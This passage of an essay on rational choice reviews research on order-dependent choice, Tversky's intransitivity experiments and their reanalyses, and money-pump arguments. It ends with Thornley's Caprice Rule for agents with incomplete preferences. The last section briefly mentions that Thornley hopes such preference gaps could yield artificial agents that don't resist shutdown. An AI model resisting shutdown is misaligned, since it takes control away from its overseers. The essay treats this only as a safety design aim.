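The result also requires the list to stay the same. A shopper who first looks for cameras on the top shelf may choose different cameras in two shops with the same stock if the shops arrange their shelves differently. The result further requires that whether an option has a property doesn't depend on the other options. If the agent eliminates options at each step by comparing them with each other, as in Tversky's rule, its choices may be very far from utility maximisation.

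### What a consistent rule has to remember

Options often arrive one at a time. *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality* (Salant, 2011) models an agent that goes through a list of options and remembers only which of several internal states it is in. After each option, the agent either stops and chooses or moves to a state that depends on its current state and the option it has just seen. Salant measures the complexity of a choice rule by the smallest number of states it requires.

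Satisficing needs only one state, even if the agent has to take the last option on the list when none is satisfactory. Maximising a strict preference over n possible options requires n − 1 states. If the options are flats, for example, an agent that has seen one must remember which it was, because it may want to choose that flat at the end. Only the best possible flat needs no state, since the agent can stop and take it immediately.

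Salant proves that under any rule with fewer than n − 1 states, the choice between some two options depends on which is listed first. Maximising a consistent preference is the simplest rule that ignores order, in the sense that all other such rules need more states. For example, a polite guest who always takes the second-best cake has to remember both the best and the second-best so far.

The rules that best balance expected utility against the number of states are more flexible kinds of satisficing, in which the standard changes with the options the agent has already seen. These rules favour options near the start of the list and give some advantage to the last one. Salant cites a 1981 American Airlines study in which travel agents booked the first flight on their screen 53% of the time and a flight from the first screen almost 92% of the time. This fits his model, but it would also fit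 travel agents who were in a hurry, and the model doesn't include time pressure, as Kellogg Insight's *Decisions, Decisions* (2012) points out.

An agent's choices can depend on the order in which she sees the options and still be consistent. A satisficer never takes an unsatisfactory option when a satisfactory one is available. Her choices therefore maximise a score with two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and the order only breaks ties. If she regards all satisfactory options as equally good, her preferences are complete and transitive.

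A threshold produces a more troublesome kind of dependence. Suppose an agent keeps its current favourite unless a new option is better by more than 5. If it sees an option worth 4 and then one worth 8, it keeps the 4. If it sees an option worth 0 before those two, it keeps the 0 when the 4 arrives and then switches to the 8. Adding a bad option to the start of the list leads it to a better choice, and no fixed ranking of the options could explain both choices.

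Salant's measure also makes maximisation look more demanding than some other measures would. Maximising over a million possible options requires 999,999 states, but an agent could record its current state with twenty binary digits, as many as there are properties on the million-level checklist. A single decision therefore needs little memory, and the difficulty is having a rule that specifies what to do in every state.

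### Consistency without accuracy

A tenant who ranks flats alphabetically by street name has complete and transitive preferences. She can apply the rule quickly, but it has nothing to do with what she wants from a flat. All the theorems above allow such an order unless we add an assumption that connects the agent's scores or criteria with its values.

Sometimes the less consistent rule is more accurate. Compare an agent that sorts values into bands 10 points wide with one that ignores differences of up to 5. Both toss a coin when they can't tell two options apart. If values are spread evenly over a much wider range, the two agents fail to rank about the same share of pairs. But the first can miss a difference of almost 10 points, while the second never misses one above 5. On average, the second agent loses a quarter less value through its coin tosses, even though its indifference is intransitive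 and the first agent's is transitive. This supports Tversky's suggestion that an intransitive method may sometimes be the better one, at least for choices between two options.

Scoring features separately can also misrepresent an agent's values when the value of one feature depends on another. Suppose a tenant wants somewhere to sit outside. Either a balcony or a garden is worth a lot to her, but both together are worth little more than one. A weighted vote that treats them as separate criteria will overrate a flat with both. She could replace them with one criterion, "has outdoor space", but first she has to understand that she values them this way.

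The problem is greater for the woman choosing between law and music if her values don't determine the weights. She could list security, pay, satisfaction and variety, mark each career as good or bad on each, and count the good marks. The careers would tie at two each. If she then added sociable hours to the list, law might win by three to two, but if she added travel instead, music might win. Either list would give her a complete and transitive ranking of every career she might consider. But if nothing she cares about favours one list over the other, a consistent ranking isn't evidence that she has found out which life she prefers.

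## What do experiments show about gaps and cycles?

Someone who decides by one attribute, unless the options are too close on it, can end up with a cycle of strict preferences. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tested whether people choose this way. He wanted to know whether he could produce reliable cycles under conditions that favour them, not how common cycles are.

### Tversky's gambles and applicants

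Tversky used five gambles, each of which pays nothing if it loses.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Neighbouring gambles differ in chance by 1/24, which is hard to see, so Tversky expected some people to ignore it and take the larger prize. The difference in chance between a and e is obvious, so he expected the same people to take e over a, which would complete a cycle.

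Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session, and Tversky kept the eight who showed signs of the pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. They played one of their chosen gambles for money, and they could not report indifference.

The first participant chose gamble a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Another participant explained afterwards that he chose by payoff when two gambles were close and by probability when they were far apart. When asked whether this might make his choices intransitive, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

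Fewer students met Tversky's screening criterion when he changed the spacing of the gambles. In a separate session with 36 other students, 13 met it with the gambles above, six when he doubled the steps in probability, and eight when he used slightly lower prizes that were 10 cents apart instead of 25. We would expect fewer to meet it with larger steps in probability if people ignore differences below some threshold, since larger steps are harder to ignore.

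In Tversky's other experiment, 36 undergraduates chose between imaginary college applicants with percentile scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. He kept the 15 who tended to go by intellectual ability when the gap in it was large and by the other scores when it was small. He then estimated how large a gap each of them needed to go by intellectual ability, and gave them new applicants with scores spaced accordingly. Across all sets of three applicants, 30.7% of the choices were intransitive. Tversky calculated that people with transitive underlying preferences and some randomness would have produced 19.9%, and people using the threshold rule 30.2%.

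This result is weaker evidence about how people choose without guidance. The students were told that intellectual ability would matter most, that the other scores had some value, and that none of the scores was perfectly reliable. A student who took this seriously had good reason to ignore small differences in intellect.

### Weak stochastic transitivity

Because a single cycle can be the result of noise, Tversky counted a person as preferring x to y only if she chose x more than half the time. Writing P(x,y) for the probability that she chooses x over y, he tested the following condition, called weak stochastic transitivity:

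if P(x,y) ≥ ½ and P(y,z) ≥ ½, then P(x,z) ≥ ½.

An agent with a fixed value for each option satisfies this condition if its errors are equally likely to favour either option. Six of Tversky's eight participants violated it, and the violation was statistically significant for five of them by his test.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that a person can violate the condition without ever having an intransitive preference. In their example, a student meets his adviser three times a week and each time offers her a choice of two places. She always picks the one nearer to where she has just taught.

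| Day | Nearest | Next | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

Over many weeks, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, though on any given day she ranks the three places consistently. The same thing can happen when a group votes by majority, as Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century.

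Regenwetter and colleagues propose a different test. They assume that a person has some complete and transitive ranking without ties each time she chooses, but that the ranking can vary from one choice to the next. Her choice probabilities must then satisfy the triangle inequality for any three options:

P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1.

Suppose someone chooses x over y 90% of the time and y over z 90% of the time. If she follows a transitive ranking that can vary from one choice to the next, it puts y above x at most 10% of the time and z above y at most 10% of the time. So at least 80% of the time it puts x above y and y above z, and hence x above z. If she chooses x over z only 70% of the time, no mixture of transitive rankings can explain her choices, even though they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

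Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the other. The adviser passes the triangle test but fails Tversky's, and the person in the last example does the reverse. With three options, 75% of all possible combinations of choice probabilities pass Tversky's test (weak stochastic transitivity) and 67% pass the triangle test.

The same problem affects the evidence for the priority heuristic, which predicts the majority's choice between gambles well. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that with three or more gambles, a group's majority choices could match the heuristic's predictions perfectly even if nobody in the group used it.

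### Fewer cycles on reanalysis

Regenwetter and colleagues applied their test to Tversky's eight participants. Six had choice proportions that broke at least one triangle inequality, but the violation was statistically significant for only one participant.

The first participant's choices show a striking pattern that is not statistically significant. This participant chose a over d 45% of the time and d over e 85% of the time. By the triangle inequality, the participant should have chosen a over e at least 30% of the time, or in 6 choices out of 20, but did so in only 3. Chance could produce this shortfall, even combined with the five other small violations.

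Tversky's data also gave less evidence against weak stochastic transitivity, the condition he tested, than he thought. Regenwetter and colleagues report that Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 and found only one significant violation. Tversky had used the ordinary chi-square distribution, which is generally wrong when a hypothesis consists of inequalities and the best-fitting probabilities lie on the edge of the range the hypothesis permits. The correction received little attention. A Bayesian analysis by Myung and colleagues in 2005 again favoured Tversky's conclusion, but Regenwetter and colleagues object that it did not consider mixtures of transitive rankings as an alternative.

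They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student chose 20 times between every pair in three sets of five gambles. One set was Tversky's, with prizes adjusted to 2007 dollars. In another, every gamble had an expected value of $8.80. The last offered gift certificates for items such as coffee, films and paperbacks. Unrelated gambles separated these choices to make earlier ones harder to remember.

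This produced 54 sets of choices, one for each student and set of gambles. Only two violated the triangle inequalities significantly, slightly fewer than the 2.7 we would expect by chance at the 5% level. But both came from the same student. If two false alarms fell at random among the 54 sets, they would belong to the same student less than 4% of the time. So this student may have had intransitive preferences, even if the other 17 did not.

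Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed data from many earlier studies. Among 107 sets of choices pooled across participants, they found four significant violations. But pooled data are weak evidence about individuals, and some of these studies let people review and change their earlier answers. One study with many choices per individual found no significant violations among five people. Another found them in four of twelve birds, far more than chance would normally produce.

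### The dispute over what varies

A test that finds few violations of transitivity is informative only if it would have found more had they existed. Regenwetter and colleagues randomly drew 1,000 sets of choice probabilities that break the triangle inequalities and simulated 20 choices per pair from each set. Their test rejected transitivity in 76.6% of cases.

But this is an average over all kinds of violation, and a person with cyclic preferences who often makes mistakes may not violate the inequalities. Suppose someone always prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, but chooses the option she doesn't prefer a third of the time. She takes x over y and y over z with probability 2/3 each, and x over z with probability 1/3. Then 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1, so she passes the triangle test, and she would pass more easily if she made more mistakes. Her choice probabilities are the same as those of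 the adviser, who is never intransitive.

Choice proportions alone cannot distinguish these two people, because they don't show which choices each person makes together. If the student asked his adviser about all three pairs on the same Monday, her answers would never form a cycle, whereas the answers of the person with cyclic preferences often would.

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, points out the assumption that a person draws a ranking at random each time she chooses. If the adviser drew a new location before each question, her answers about the three pairs would form a cycle a third of the time, even though each answer came from a transitive ranking. If she kept the same location for a whole set of questions, her answers would never form a cycle. A rival approach allows true preferences to vary but adds errors. Researchers estimate how often people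 err by repeating a question while their preferences are unlikely to have changed.

Summaries of attempts to repeat Tversky's study conflict. *Risky Decision Making*, a 2016 article on another possible source of cycles, reports that recent studies had not reproduced his pattern, and cites two studies by Birnbaum and colleagues and the one by Regenwetter and colleagues. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, describe a review of six replications that found many individuals who violated weak stochastic transitivity in the predicted way. These summaries conflict less than they seem to, because the review used the condition that Regenwetter and colleagues reject, and a group can be mostly transitive even if a few people in it are not.

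The review also fitted a simplified version of Tversky's additive difference model. In that model, a person takes the difference between two options on each attribute, converts it into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds up the results. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this rule is always transitive only if each advantage is proportional to the difference. Otherwise, some set of options will produce a cycle, so a person can have intransitive preferences even if she considers every attribute. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) compares explanations of this kind with ones in which people ignore some attributes.

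Tversky's gambles don't settle whether people have a consistent evaluation behind their choices. A participant who takes a over b and e over a may be following a threshold rule, as one of Tversky's participants said he was. Or she may care more about the chance of winning on some days and more about the size of the prize on others. Either way, she could have an exact evaluation of the gambles that her choices don't follow, or she could have no settled view of how much chance of winning she would give up for a larger prize.

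### When an intransitive rule helps

When people choose between gambles, only the participant can say which option is better. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, instead used a task with right answers. Twenty-eight participants watched two streams of nine bars, one on each side of a screen, with a new pair every 0.4 seconds. They had to choose the stream whose bars were taller on average, and earned more for accuracy.

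In some trials, three streams had the same average, but A had a taller bar than B in six of nine pairs, B had a taller bar than C in six of nine, and C had a taller bar than A in six of nine. Participants chose A over B 61% of the time, B over C 63% and C over A 62%. Slowing the bars to one pair per second left the effect much the same, so the participants weren't just failing to keep up.

Tsetsos and colleagues explain this with a rule they call selective integration. At each step the person compares the two bars, adds the taller bar's height in full to its stream's total, and multiplies the shorter bar's height by 1 − w before adding it to the other total. She weighs both bars equally if w is 0, but if w is above 0, she loses some of the information about whichever option has the shorter bar at that step.

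In the example of the Christmas ornaments, each box has a total appeal of 3. Box 1 scores 2, 1 and 0 for its red, green and blue balls, and box 2 scores 0, 2 and 1. If w is 0.5, the shopper counts box 1 as 2 + 0.5 + 0 = 2.5 and box 2 as 0 + 2 + 1 = 3, so she prefers box 2. In the same way, she prefers box 3 to box 2 and box 1 to box 3.

The rule also makes her respond weakly to improvements. If the red ball in box 1 becomes more appealing by 0.3, box 1 has the higher total, but she still counts it as 2.8 against 3 for box 2. Tsetsos and colleagues tested something similar by raising the bars in one stream. Participants became more likely to choose the improved stream, but they were less accurate when that stream had the taller bar less often. They had noticed the improvement, but the bias against that stream reduced its effect.

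The selective rule can help a person pick the better option when errors arise in comparing the totals. Suppose x gives readings of 6 and 6, and y gives 5 and 4. The totals are 12 and 9 with equal weighting, and 12 and 4.5 with w at 0.5. If the person's error in judging the difference between the totals follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, she picks x about 73% of the time with equal weighting and 93% with the selective rule. She picks x more often because shrinking the weaker readings widens the difference from 3 to 7.5, so the error is less likely to reverse her choice.

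The selective rule can worsen her choices if she misreads the bars themselves. Suppose she reads y's first bar as 8 instead of 5. Equal weighting now gives 12 for each option, so she has an even chance of choosing x. The selective rule gives x 3 + 6 = 9 and y 8 + 2 = 10, so she picks y, the worse option.

In their simulations, Tsetsos and colleagues drew the values of two options from bell curves with different averages and the same spread. When there was noise only in the readings, equal weighting was the most accurate rule. When there was also noise in adding up the evidence, the most accurate rule had a w above 0. The best value of w grew with this later noise and fell back towards 0 as noise in the readings increased. So a rule that sometimes produces cycles can be the most accurate one for an agent that makes errors when adding up evidence, but this doesn't show that intransitive choice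 is better in general. The cycles themselves don't improve accuracy, because they arise among equally good options, where the choice doesn't matter for the task.

Tsetsos and colleagues report that people with more late noise relied more on selective integration. *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* (2022) found a similar relationship in another task, where people with noisier choices had higher estimates of w (correlation above 0.43). These findings fit the idea that people adapt the rule to their own limits, but a correlation can't show that noise led them to adopt it.

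### Were these cycles real?

Each participant in the first experiment saw many different sets of streams, so the results could not establish that any individual had a stable cycle. Tsetsos and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, in which 21 participants chose repeatedly between the same three job candidates. Bars again stood for the candidates' scores, this time on three attributes marked by colour. Eleven participants significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity, but only three violated the triangle inequalities.

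Tsetsos and colleagues consider the triangle test too conservative for their purposes, and the averages from their first experiment show why. Someone who matched those averages would choose A over B 61% of the time, B over C 63% and C over A 62%. P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) would then be 0.61 + 0.63 − 0.38 = 0.86, and a violation requires a value above 1. A steady but modest bias towards the option with more wins will therefore pass the test however many trials the experimenter runs.

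Participants in this experiment were right between 85% and 98% of the time on ordinary trials, which would be surprising if they had ignored two of the three attributes. This counts against one possible defense of transitive preferences, that people's attention wanders. A participant who remembered only one attribute, picked at random, would choose the candidate with more wins two-thirds of the time, and each choice would follow a transitive ranking by that attribute.

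In *Reply to Davis-Stober et al.* (2016), Tsetsos and colleagues deny that their findings are artefacts of combining data. They say people depart from rational choice theory when their estimate of one option's attributes changes with the attributes of the other option. Davis-Stober, Brown, Park and Regenwetter show how to interpret the selective integration model instead within a random utility framework, in which the values of options vary from one occasion to the next. The two sides agree on much of the data but disagree about which probabilistic model of transitivity to use.

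A more direct test of whether people score options separately is to keep the options the same and change how their parts are paired. Mezzadri and Woodford did this in *Sources of Imprecision*, where participants compared two sequences of numbers under three conditions that differed only in the pairing. Participants did best when the paired numbers were close in size. If they had worked out a value for each sequence separately, the pairing should have made no difference. This supports the view that people compare as they go along, a kind of procedure that can lead to cycles. But the participants were adding up numbers in a laboratory, and the result may not extend to choices such as a career, where a person can write down a score for each option.

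### Can choices reveal a gap?

Nearly all of these experiments made people choose an option, so a participant with a gap would have appeared to have a strict preference. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that this imposes completeness on every recorded choice, and they think it unrealistic to rule out indifference or lack of preference when the trade-offs are complicated. They recommend letting people report indifference. In a 2010 study that did so, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober found that a mixture of complete and transitive rankings that allow ties could also account for the answers.

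An "indifferent" button doesn't separate indifference from a gap, since a participant with a gap has no better button to press. Adding a slightly improved version of one option would help. Suppose someone comparing a music career with a legal one always prefers a better-paid version of the legal career to the original. If her ranking is complete and transitive each time she answers, even if it changes between answers, she can't be indifferent between music and both legal careers at the same time. So the share of occasions on which she reports no preference between music and the original legal career, plus the same share for music and the better-paid one, can't exceed 100%. If each share were 80%, changes in her ranking couldn't explain it. She would have a gap, or she would be comparing music with law too coarsely to notice the raise.

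Experimenters can also let people postpone a choice, or let a coin decide it, at a small cost. Someone who is exactly indifferent gains nothing by waiting, so she should not pay to wait. But someone with a gap may also refuse to pay if she thinks waiting won't close it, and someone who pays may only want time to finish thinking. Under expected-utility theory, paying to toss a coin also counts against exact indifference, because an indifferent person would value the toss no more than either option. But people might pay for the toss to avoid responsibility for the decision or the effort of making it.

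*Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) analyses two online experiments that Paola Manzini ran with members of a social network for knitters. In one, 277 people chose a dress pattern from every possible menu of two, three or four dresses. In the other, 336 people chose from 16 menus of ponchos. For 195 people (70%) in the first experiment and 169 (50%) in the second, all of the person's choices fit a single strict ranking.

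With four dresses there are 11 menus and 20,736 possible patterns of choice, of which only 24 fit a strict ranking. Someone who chose at random would have about one chance in 860 of fitting one, so most of the knitters in the first experiment chose very consistently. But this doesn't show that their preferences were complete. A gap between the two dresses a knitter liked least would affect only one menu, and her choices would fit a strict ranking whichever dress she took. A gap between her two favourites would affect four menus. If she tossed a coin each time, she would still look consistent one time in eight, and if she always took the same one, she would look consistent every time.

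Akgün and Gerasimou then examine the people whose choices no single ranking could explain. A limited-attention model, in which a person has a complete and transitive ranking but overlooks some of the options, fits 75 of the 82 such people in the dress experiment and all 167 in the poncho experiment. But the model can fit very many patterns of choice, so its good fit is weaker evidence than it may seem.

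A cycle may tell us little about a person's ranking. In one of Akgün and Gerasimou's examples, a person chooses x from x and y, y from y and z, z from x and z, and x when all three are available. She might rank x above y and y above z, but have overlooked x when only x and z were on offer. On a variant of the model in which people overlook more options in larger menus, she could instead rank y first, z second and x last. Both rankings are complete and transitive, but x is better for her than z on the first and worse on the second. Akgün and Gerasimou find 11 combinations of ranking and attention that fit these four choices under the first version of the model and six under the variant. They suggest narrowing the list by favouring explanations on which people overlook as little as possible, but this rule adds no evidence about what the person noticed.

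### Do people want to obey the axioms?

People who sometimes violate transitivity may regard the violations as mistakes. When Tversky interviewed the participants who had chosen between applicants, none realised that their choices had been intransitive, and some firmly denied it and asked to see the record. One student, on seeing it, said that he must have made a mistake somewhere. But when Tversky explained the threshold rule, the student called it a reasonable way to choose and thought he had probably used it before.

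In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested people's attitudes to six axioms in an experiment with money at stake. They explained each axiom with coloured circles and asked participants whether they wanted some of their choices to be made automatically according to it. For example, someone who accepted transitivity and chose lottery A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C, while someone who declined would make that choice herself. Participants then made choices between lotteries where they were likely to violate the axioms. When someone violated an axiom she had accepted, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed her the conflict and let her change her choices, give up the axiom, do some of both, or leave everything as it was.

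Participants accepted the axioms about 85% of the time. To check that they weren't simply accepting every rule, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that would choose C over A for someone who had chosen A over B and B over C. Participants accepted these opposite rules about 10% of the time. Yet those who accepted an axiom violated it about as often as those who preferred to choose for themselves.

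In 47% of the conflicts, participants changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom. They gave up the axiom in only 13%. In just over a third, they still wanted the axiom to choose for them but kept choices that violated it. So not every violation is an error that people correct once they see it.

These figures combine transitivity with five other axioms, including independence, so we can't infer from them how people respond to cycles in particular. Completeness was not among the six axioms, and the experiment could not have tested it, because Nielsen and Rehbeck defined preferring one lottery to another as choosing it, and they acknowledge that they could not identify indifference.

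In a shorter online experiment on the independence axiom, people who scored lower on a test of whether they check their intuitive answers were more likely to revise their choices to satisfy the axiom. This may be because more of their violations had been slips, or because they had less confidence in their original choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the finding as only suggestive.

A person's willingness to revise her choices also doesn't show that she had a consistent ranking to begin with. Someone who has chosen A over B, B over C and C over A can restore transitivity by reversing any one of the three choices, and the one she reverses determines whether A, B or C ends up at the top. Unless she reverses the same choice whenever she faces the same cycle, we know only that she wants her choices to be transitive.

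## Do gaps and cycles make an agent lose by its own standards?

Many philosophers think that preferences are irrational if they expose an agent to a money pump, in which a series of trades the agent finds acceptable leaves it with something worse than what it could have kept. Gustafsson adds the condition that the agent must know in advance which offers it will face, because losing to someone who knows more need not be a sign of irrationality.

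### A cycle of strict preferences

The first published example dates from 1955. A university dean can offer a candidate one of three posts: full professor at $5,000 a year, associate professor at $5,500, or assistant professor at $6,000. The candidate prefers the higher rank when the salaries differ by $500, but the higher salary when they differ by $1,000. So she prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full.

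She starts with the full professorship. She pays the dean $20 to swap it for the assistant professorship, another $20 to move to the associate professorship, and another $20 to return to the full professorship. She is back in her original post with $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

The scheme works if she is willing to pay a little to get what she prefers and treats every offer as if it were the last. It works even if she remembers that she had the full professorship an hour ago, because remembering this doesn't change which of two posts she prefers now.

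Foresight would help her if she knew that the dean would make only these three offers. She would accept the third, so accepting the second would leave her a full professor and $60 poorer. If she refused the second, she would be an assistant professor and only $20 poorer, which she prefers. So she would accept the first offer and refuse the second. Reasoning from the last choice back to the first is called backward induction.

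But Gustafsson shows that a cleverer dean could exploit her foresight. The dean first asks for $20 to leave her in the full professorship and make no more offers. If she refuses, he will offer to swap it for the associate professorship for free. If she refuses that too, he will offer the assistant professorship instead, also for free.

- At the last offer, she would take the assistant professorship, because she prefers it to the full one.
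- At the second offer, she is therefore choosing between associate and assistant, and would take associate.
- At the first offer, she is therefore choosing between paying $20 to stay a full professor and becoming an associate professor. As long as she prefers the full professorship by more than $20, she pays.

She could have kept the full professorship for nothing by refusing all three offers, but she can foresee that she wouldn't refuse them.

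She could avoid the loss by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to that decision. But at the last offer, she would have to remain a full professor while preferring to be an assistant professor. Gustafsson thinks this would be irrational, since her preferences are supposed to reflect everything she cares about. His objection is weaker if her preference comes only from a coarse rule, because she may then have good reason not to trust it.

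### Small losses that add up

The earlier agent has options worth 8, 4 and 0, and notices only differences greater than 5. Suppose it starts with the option worth 8 and accepts any swap that doesn't seem to make it worse off.

1. Someone offers it 4 in exchange for 8. It notices no difference and accepts.
2. The same person offers it 0 in exchange for 4. It again notices no difference and accepts.
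3. The same person offers to return the 8 for a fee worth 2. This would leave the agent with 6, which is noticeably better than 0, so it accepts.

The agent has its original option back but has lost 2 points, and it will lose another 2 in each further round. The pump requires an agent that doesn't look ahead, ignores what it has given up, and will swap without seeing any benefit.

If the agent swaps only when it notices an improvement, it keeps the 8, but it would also refuse to swap a 4 for an 8. It may also be easy to bribe. If it compares sums of money exactly but other things coarsely, a one-cent bonus will persuade it to make each of the first two swaps, so the exploiter spends two cents to collect the fee. Gustafsson uses small changes of this kind to turn intransitive indifference into a cycle of strict preferences. He replies that if a small change doesn't break the agent's indifference,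 that indifference is as insensitive to small changes as a gap, which exposes the agent to a pump designed for gaps.

An agent that knows both swaps are coming can avoid the simple version. It can see that accepting the first swap might lead to 0, which is noticeably worse than 8, and can't lead to anything noticeably better than 8, so it has a reason to refuse.

An agent that can't look ahead can partly protect itself by remembering what it has given up. It trades an option worth 8 points for one worth 4, but then refuses one worth 0 because that is noticeably worse than the 8 it used to have, so it loses 4 points instead of 8. However many swaps follow, this rule will keep it within 5 points of the best option it has held.

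### From A+ to B to A

The woman choosing between law and music faces a different money pump. Let A be the legal career, A+ the same career with $1,000 more a year, and B the clarinettist's career. She prefers A+ to A but has a gap between B and each of the legal options.

She starts with A+. Someone offers her B, and since she doesn't prefer A+ to B, she swaps. The same person then offers her A, and since she doesn't prefer B to A, she swaps again. She ends up with A when she could have kept A+.

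Her preferences permit both swaps but don't require either. If she tosses a coin each time, she will keep A+ half the time and end up with B or A a quarter of the time each. If she looks ahead, she can see that the first swap might lead to something worse than A+ and can't lead to anything she prefers to it. Gustafsson argues that she should therefore refuse that swap.

He then designs a pump that exploits this caution. Suppose the woman has A and knows that she will get up to four offers, each of which comes only if she has refused the ones before:

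1. A with $1,000 less a year
2. A with $2,000 less a year
3. B
4. B with slightly lower pay

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps A at full pay. Suppose that none of these changes in pay closes the gap between law and music. At the fourth offer, she might choose either career. She should therefore take B at the third, since refusing might leave her with the worse version of B and can't get her anything she prefers to B. So at the second offer, she is choosing between A with $2,000 less and B, and might take either. At the first offer, she therefore accepts the $1,000 pay cut, since refusing might leave her with A at $2,000 less and can't get her anything she prefers to A with $1,000 less.

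### The Caprice Rule

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes a simple defence. An agent that has turned down an option should not later choose anything it strictly disprefers to that option. He writes about advanced artificial agents, but the rule would also work for the woman. Once she has swapped A+ for B, she refuses A and stays with B.

The rule also protects her from the pump with four offers. By the fourth offer she has turned down B, so she won't accept B with lower pay. That means she doesn't need to take B at the third offer as a precaution. She also won't accept a $2,000 pay cut after refusing one of $1,000, so she has no reason to accept the first offer.

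Thornley proves that following the rule never requires an agent to choose against its strict preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent knows which trades are coming and can use backward induction. Suppose the rule did require this. Then the agent has turned down x, the rule forbids y because y is worse than x, and the only alternative is z, which is worse than y. By transitivity, z is also worse than x. An agent with foresight would have seen that turning down x could only lead to something worse, so it would have taken x.

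Thornley later gives a more general version, which he calls the Caprice Rule. It applies to an agent whose incomplete preferences can be represented with several utility functions, such as one for each weight the woman might give to security. The agent must not follow a series of trades if another available series would lead to a result at least as good on every utility function and better on at least one. It may choose arbitrarily among the remaining series.

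The Caprice Rule also applies to future trades. Suppose the woman has A, and someone will offer her B for it and then A+ for B. If she swaps only when she strictly prefers the new option, she will keep A and miss A+. The Caprice Rule forbids her to keep A, because she can get A+ by swapping twice.

Gustafsson considers a similar policy, on which an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. He agrees that if rationality required this policy, his argument for completeness would be blocked, but he doubts that rationality does require it. At the fourth offer, the B that the woman turned down is no longer available, so he regards it as a sunk cost. Since she doesn't prefer A to the worse version of B, he sees nothing irrational in her taking the worse B.

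This is a good objection to the claim that rational agents must follow the rule. But Thornley needs only the weaker claim that an agent with gaps can follow it without choosing against its preferences. An agent that follows the rule won't lose by its own standards because of its gaps, even if breaking the rule would not be irrational.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) extends the defence to agents whose preferences aren't fully transitive. It builds on Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), which argues that rationality requires only Suzumura consistency. The woman meets this condition. The agent that notices only differences greater than 5 does not, because it is indifferent between 0 and 4 and between 4 and 8, but strictly prefers 8 to 0. Petersen proves that if an agent is Suzumura consistent and discards options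 in a suitable way, no money pump that is free of uncertainty can force it into a loss, even if it never looks ahead. To avoid losses that its preferences merely permit, it also needs to look ahead and break ties in favour of plans that no earlier alternative beat.

### Can a bounded agent follow it?

The part of the rule that looks back requires little memory. If the agent has turned down both x and y and strictly prefers x, it can forget y, because anything worse than y is also worse than x. It needs to remember only the best options it has refused, none of which it prefers to another. For the woman, these might be one legal career and one musical one. An agent that cares about many conflicting things would have to remember more options and compare each new offer with all of them.

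Without foresight, however, this part of the rule can forbid every available option. Suppose the woman gives up A+ for a chance to see other offers, and then gets only two, A and A with a pay cut. Both are worse than A+, so the rule forbids both. A bounded agent would need an exception that lets it take the best remaining option.

Looking ahead is harder, because with twenty offers to accept or refuse one by one, an agent has more than a million possible plans. John Wentworth also objects that real agents seldom know which trades are coming. Thornley replies that an agent can treat an uncertain series of trades as a lottery. Suppose the woman has A and can swap it for B, after which there is a 50% chance that someone will offer her A+. If she would accept A+, the swap gives her an even chance of A+ or B. She may have no preference between this lottery and A, in which case she can choose either.

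A critic of Thornley's reply thinks the agent should swap. If the offer of A+ comes, she will do better than A, and if it doesn't, she will have B, which she doesn't regard as worse than A. But Thornley points out that this reasoning leads to cycles if we apply it generally. Suppose B− and B+ are slightly worse and slightly better versions of B, and A− is a slightly worse version of A. It would then require her to prefer B to a lottery between B− and A+, that lottery to A, A to a lottery between A− and B+, and that lottery to B.

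Under uncertainty, gaps can also make an agent lose by its own standards in a single choice. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two envelopes contains the legal contract and which the musical one, and someone adds a dollar to the left envelope. However the coin lands, the woman has no preference between the envelopes' contents. But the left envelope gives her the same chance of each career as the right one, plus a dollar. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she must prefer the left envelope. An agent can accept this and keep its gaps, but the Caprice Rule would then need to compare chances as well as final results.

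### Does the rule gradually close the gaps?

After the woman gives up A+ for B, the rule prevents her from taking A, so she acts as if she preferred B to A. Some critics think that an agent that keeps following the rule will eventually act as if its preferences were complete. This matters to Thornley because he hopes to use gaps to design artificial agents that don't resist being shut down.

He answers that the agent will act this way only when, for every pair of options with a gap between them, it has turned down something better than one of the two. This might take a very long time or never happen.

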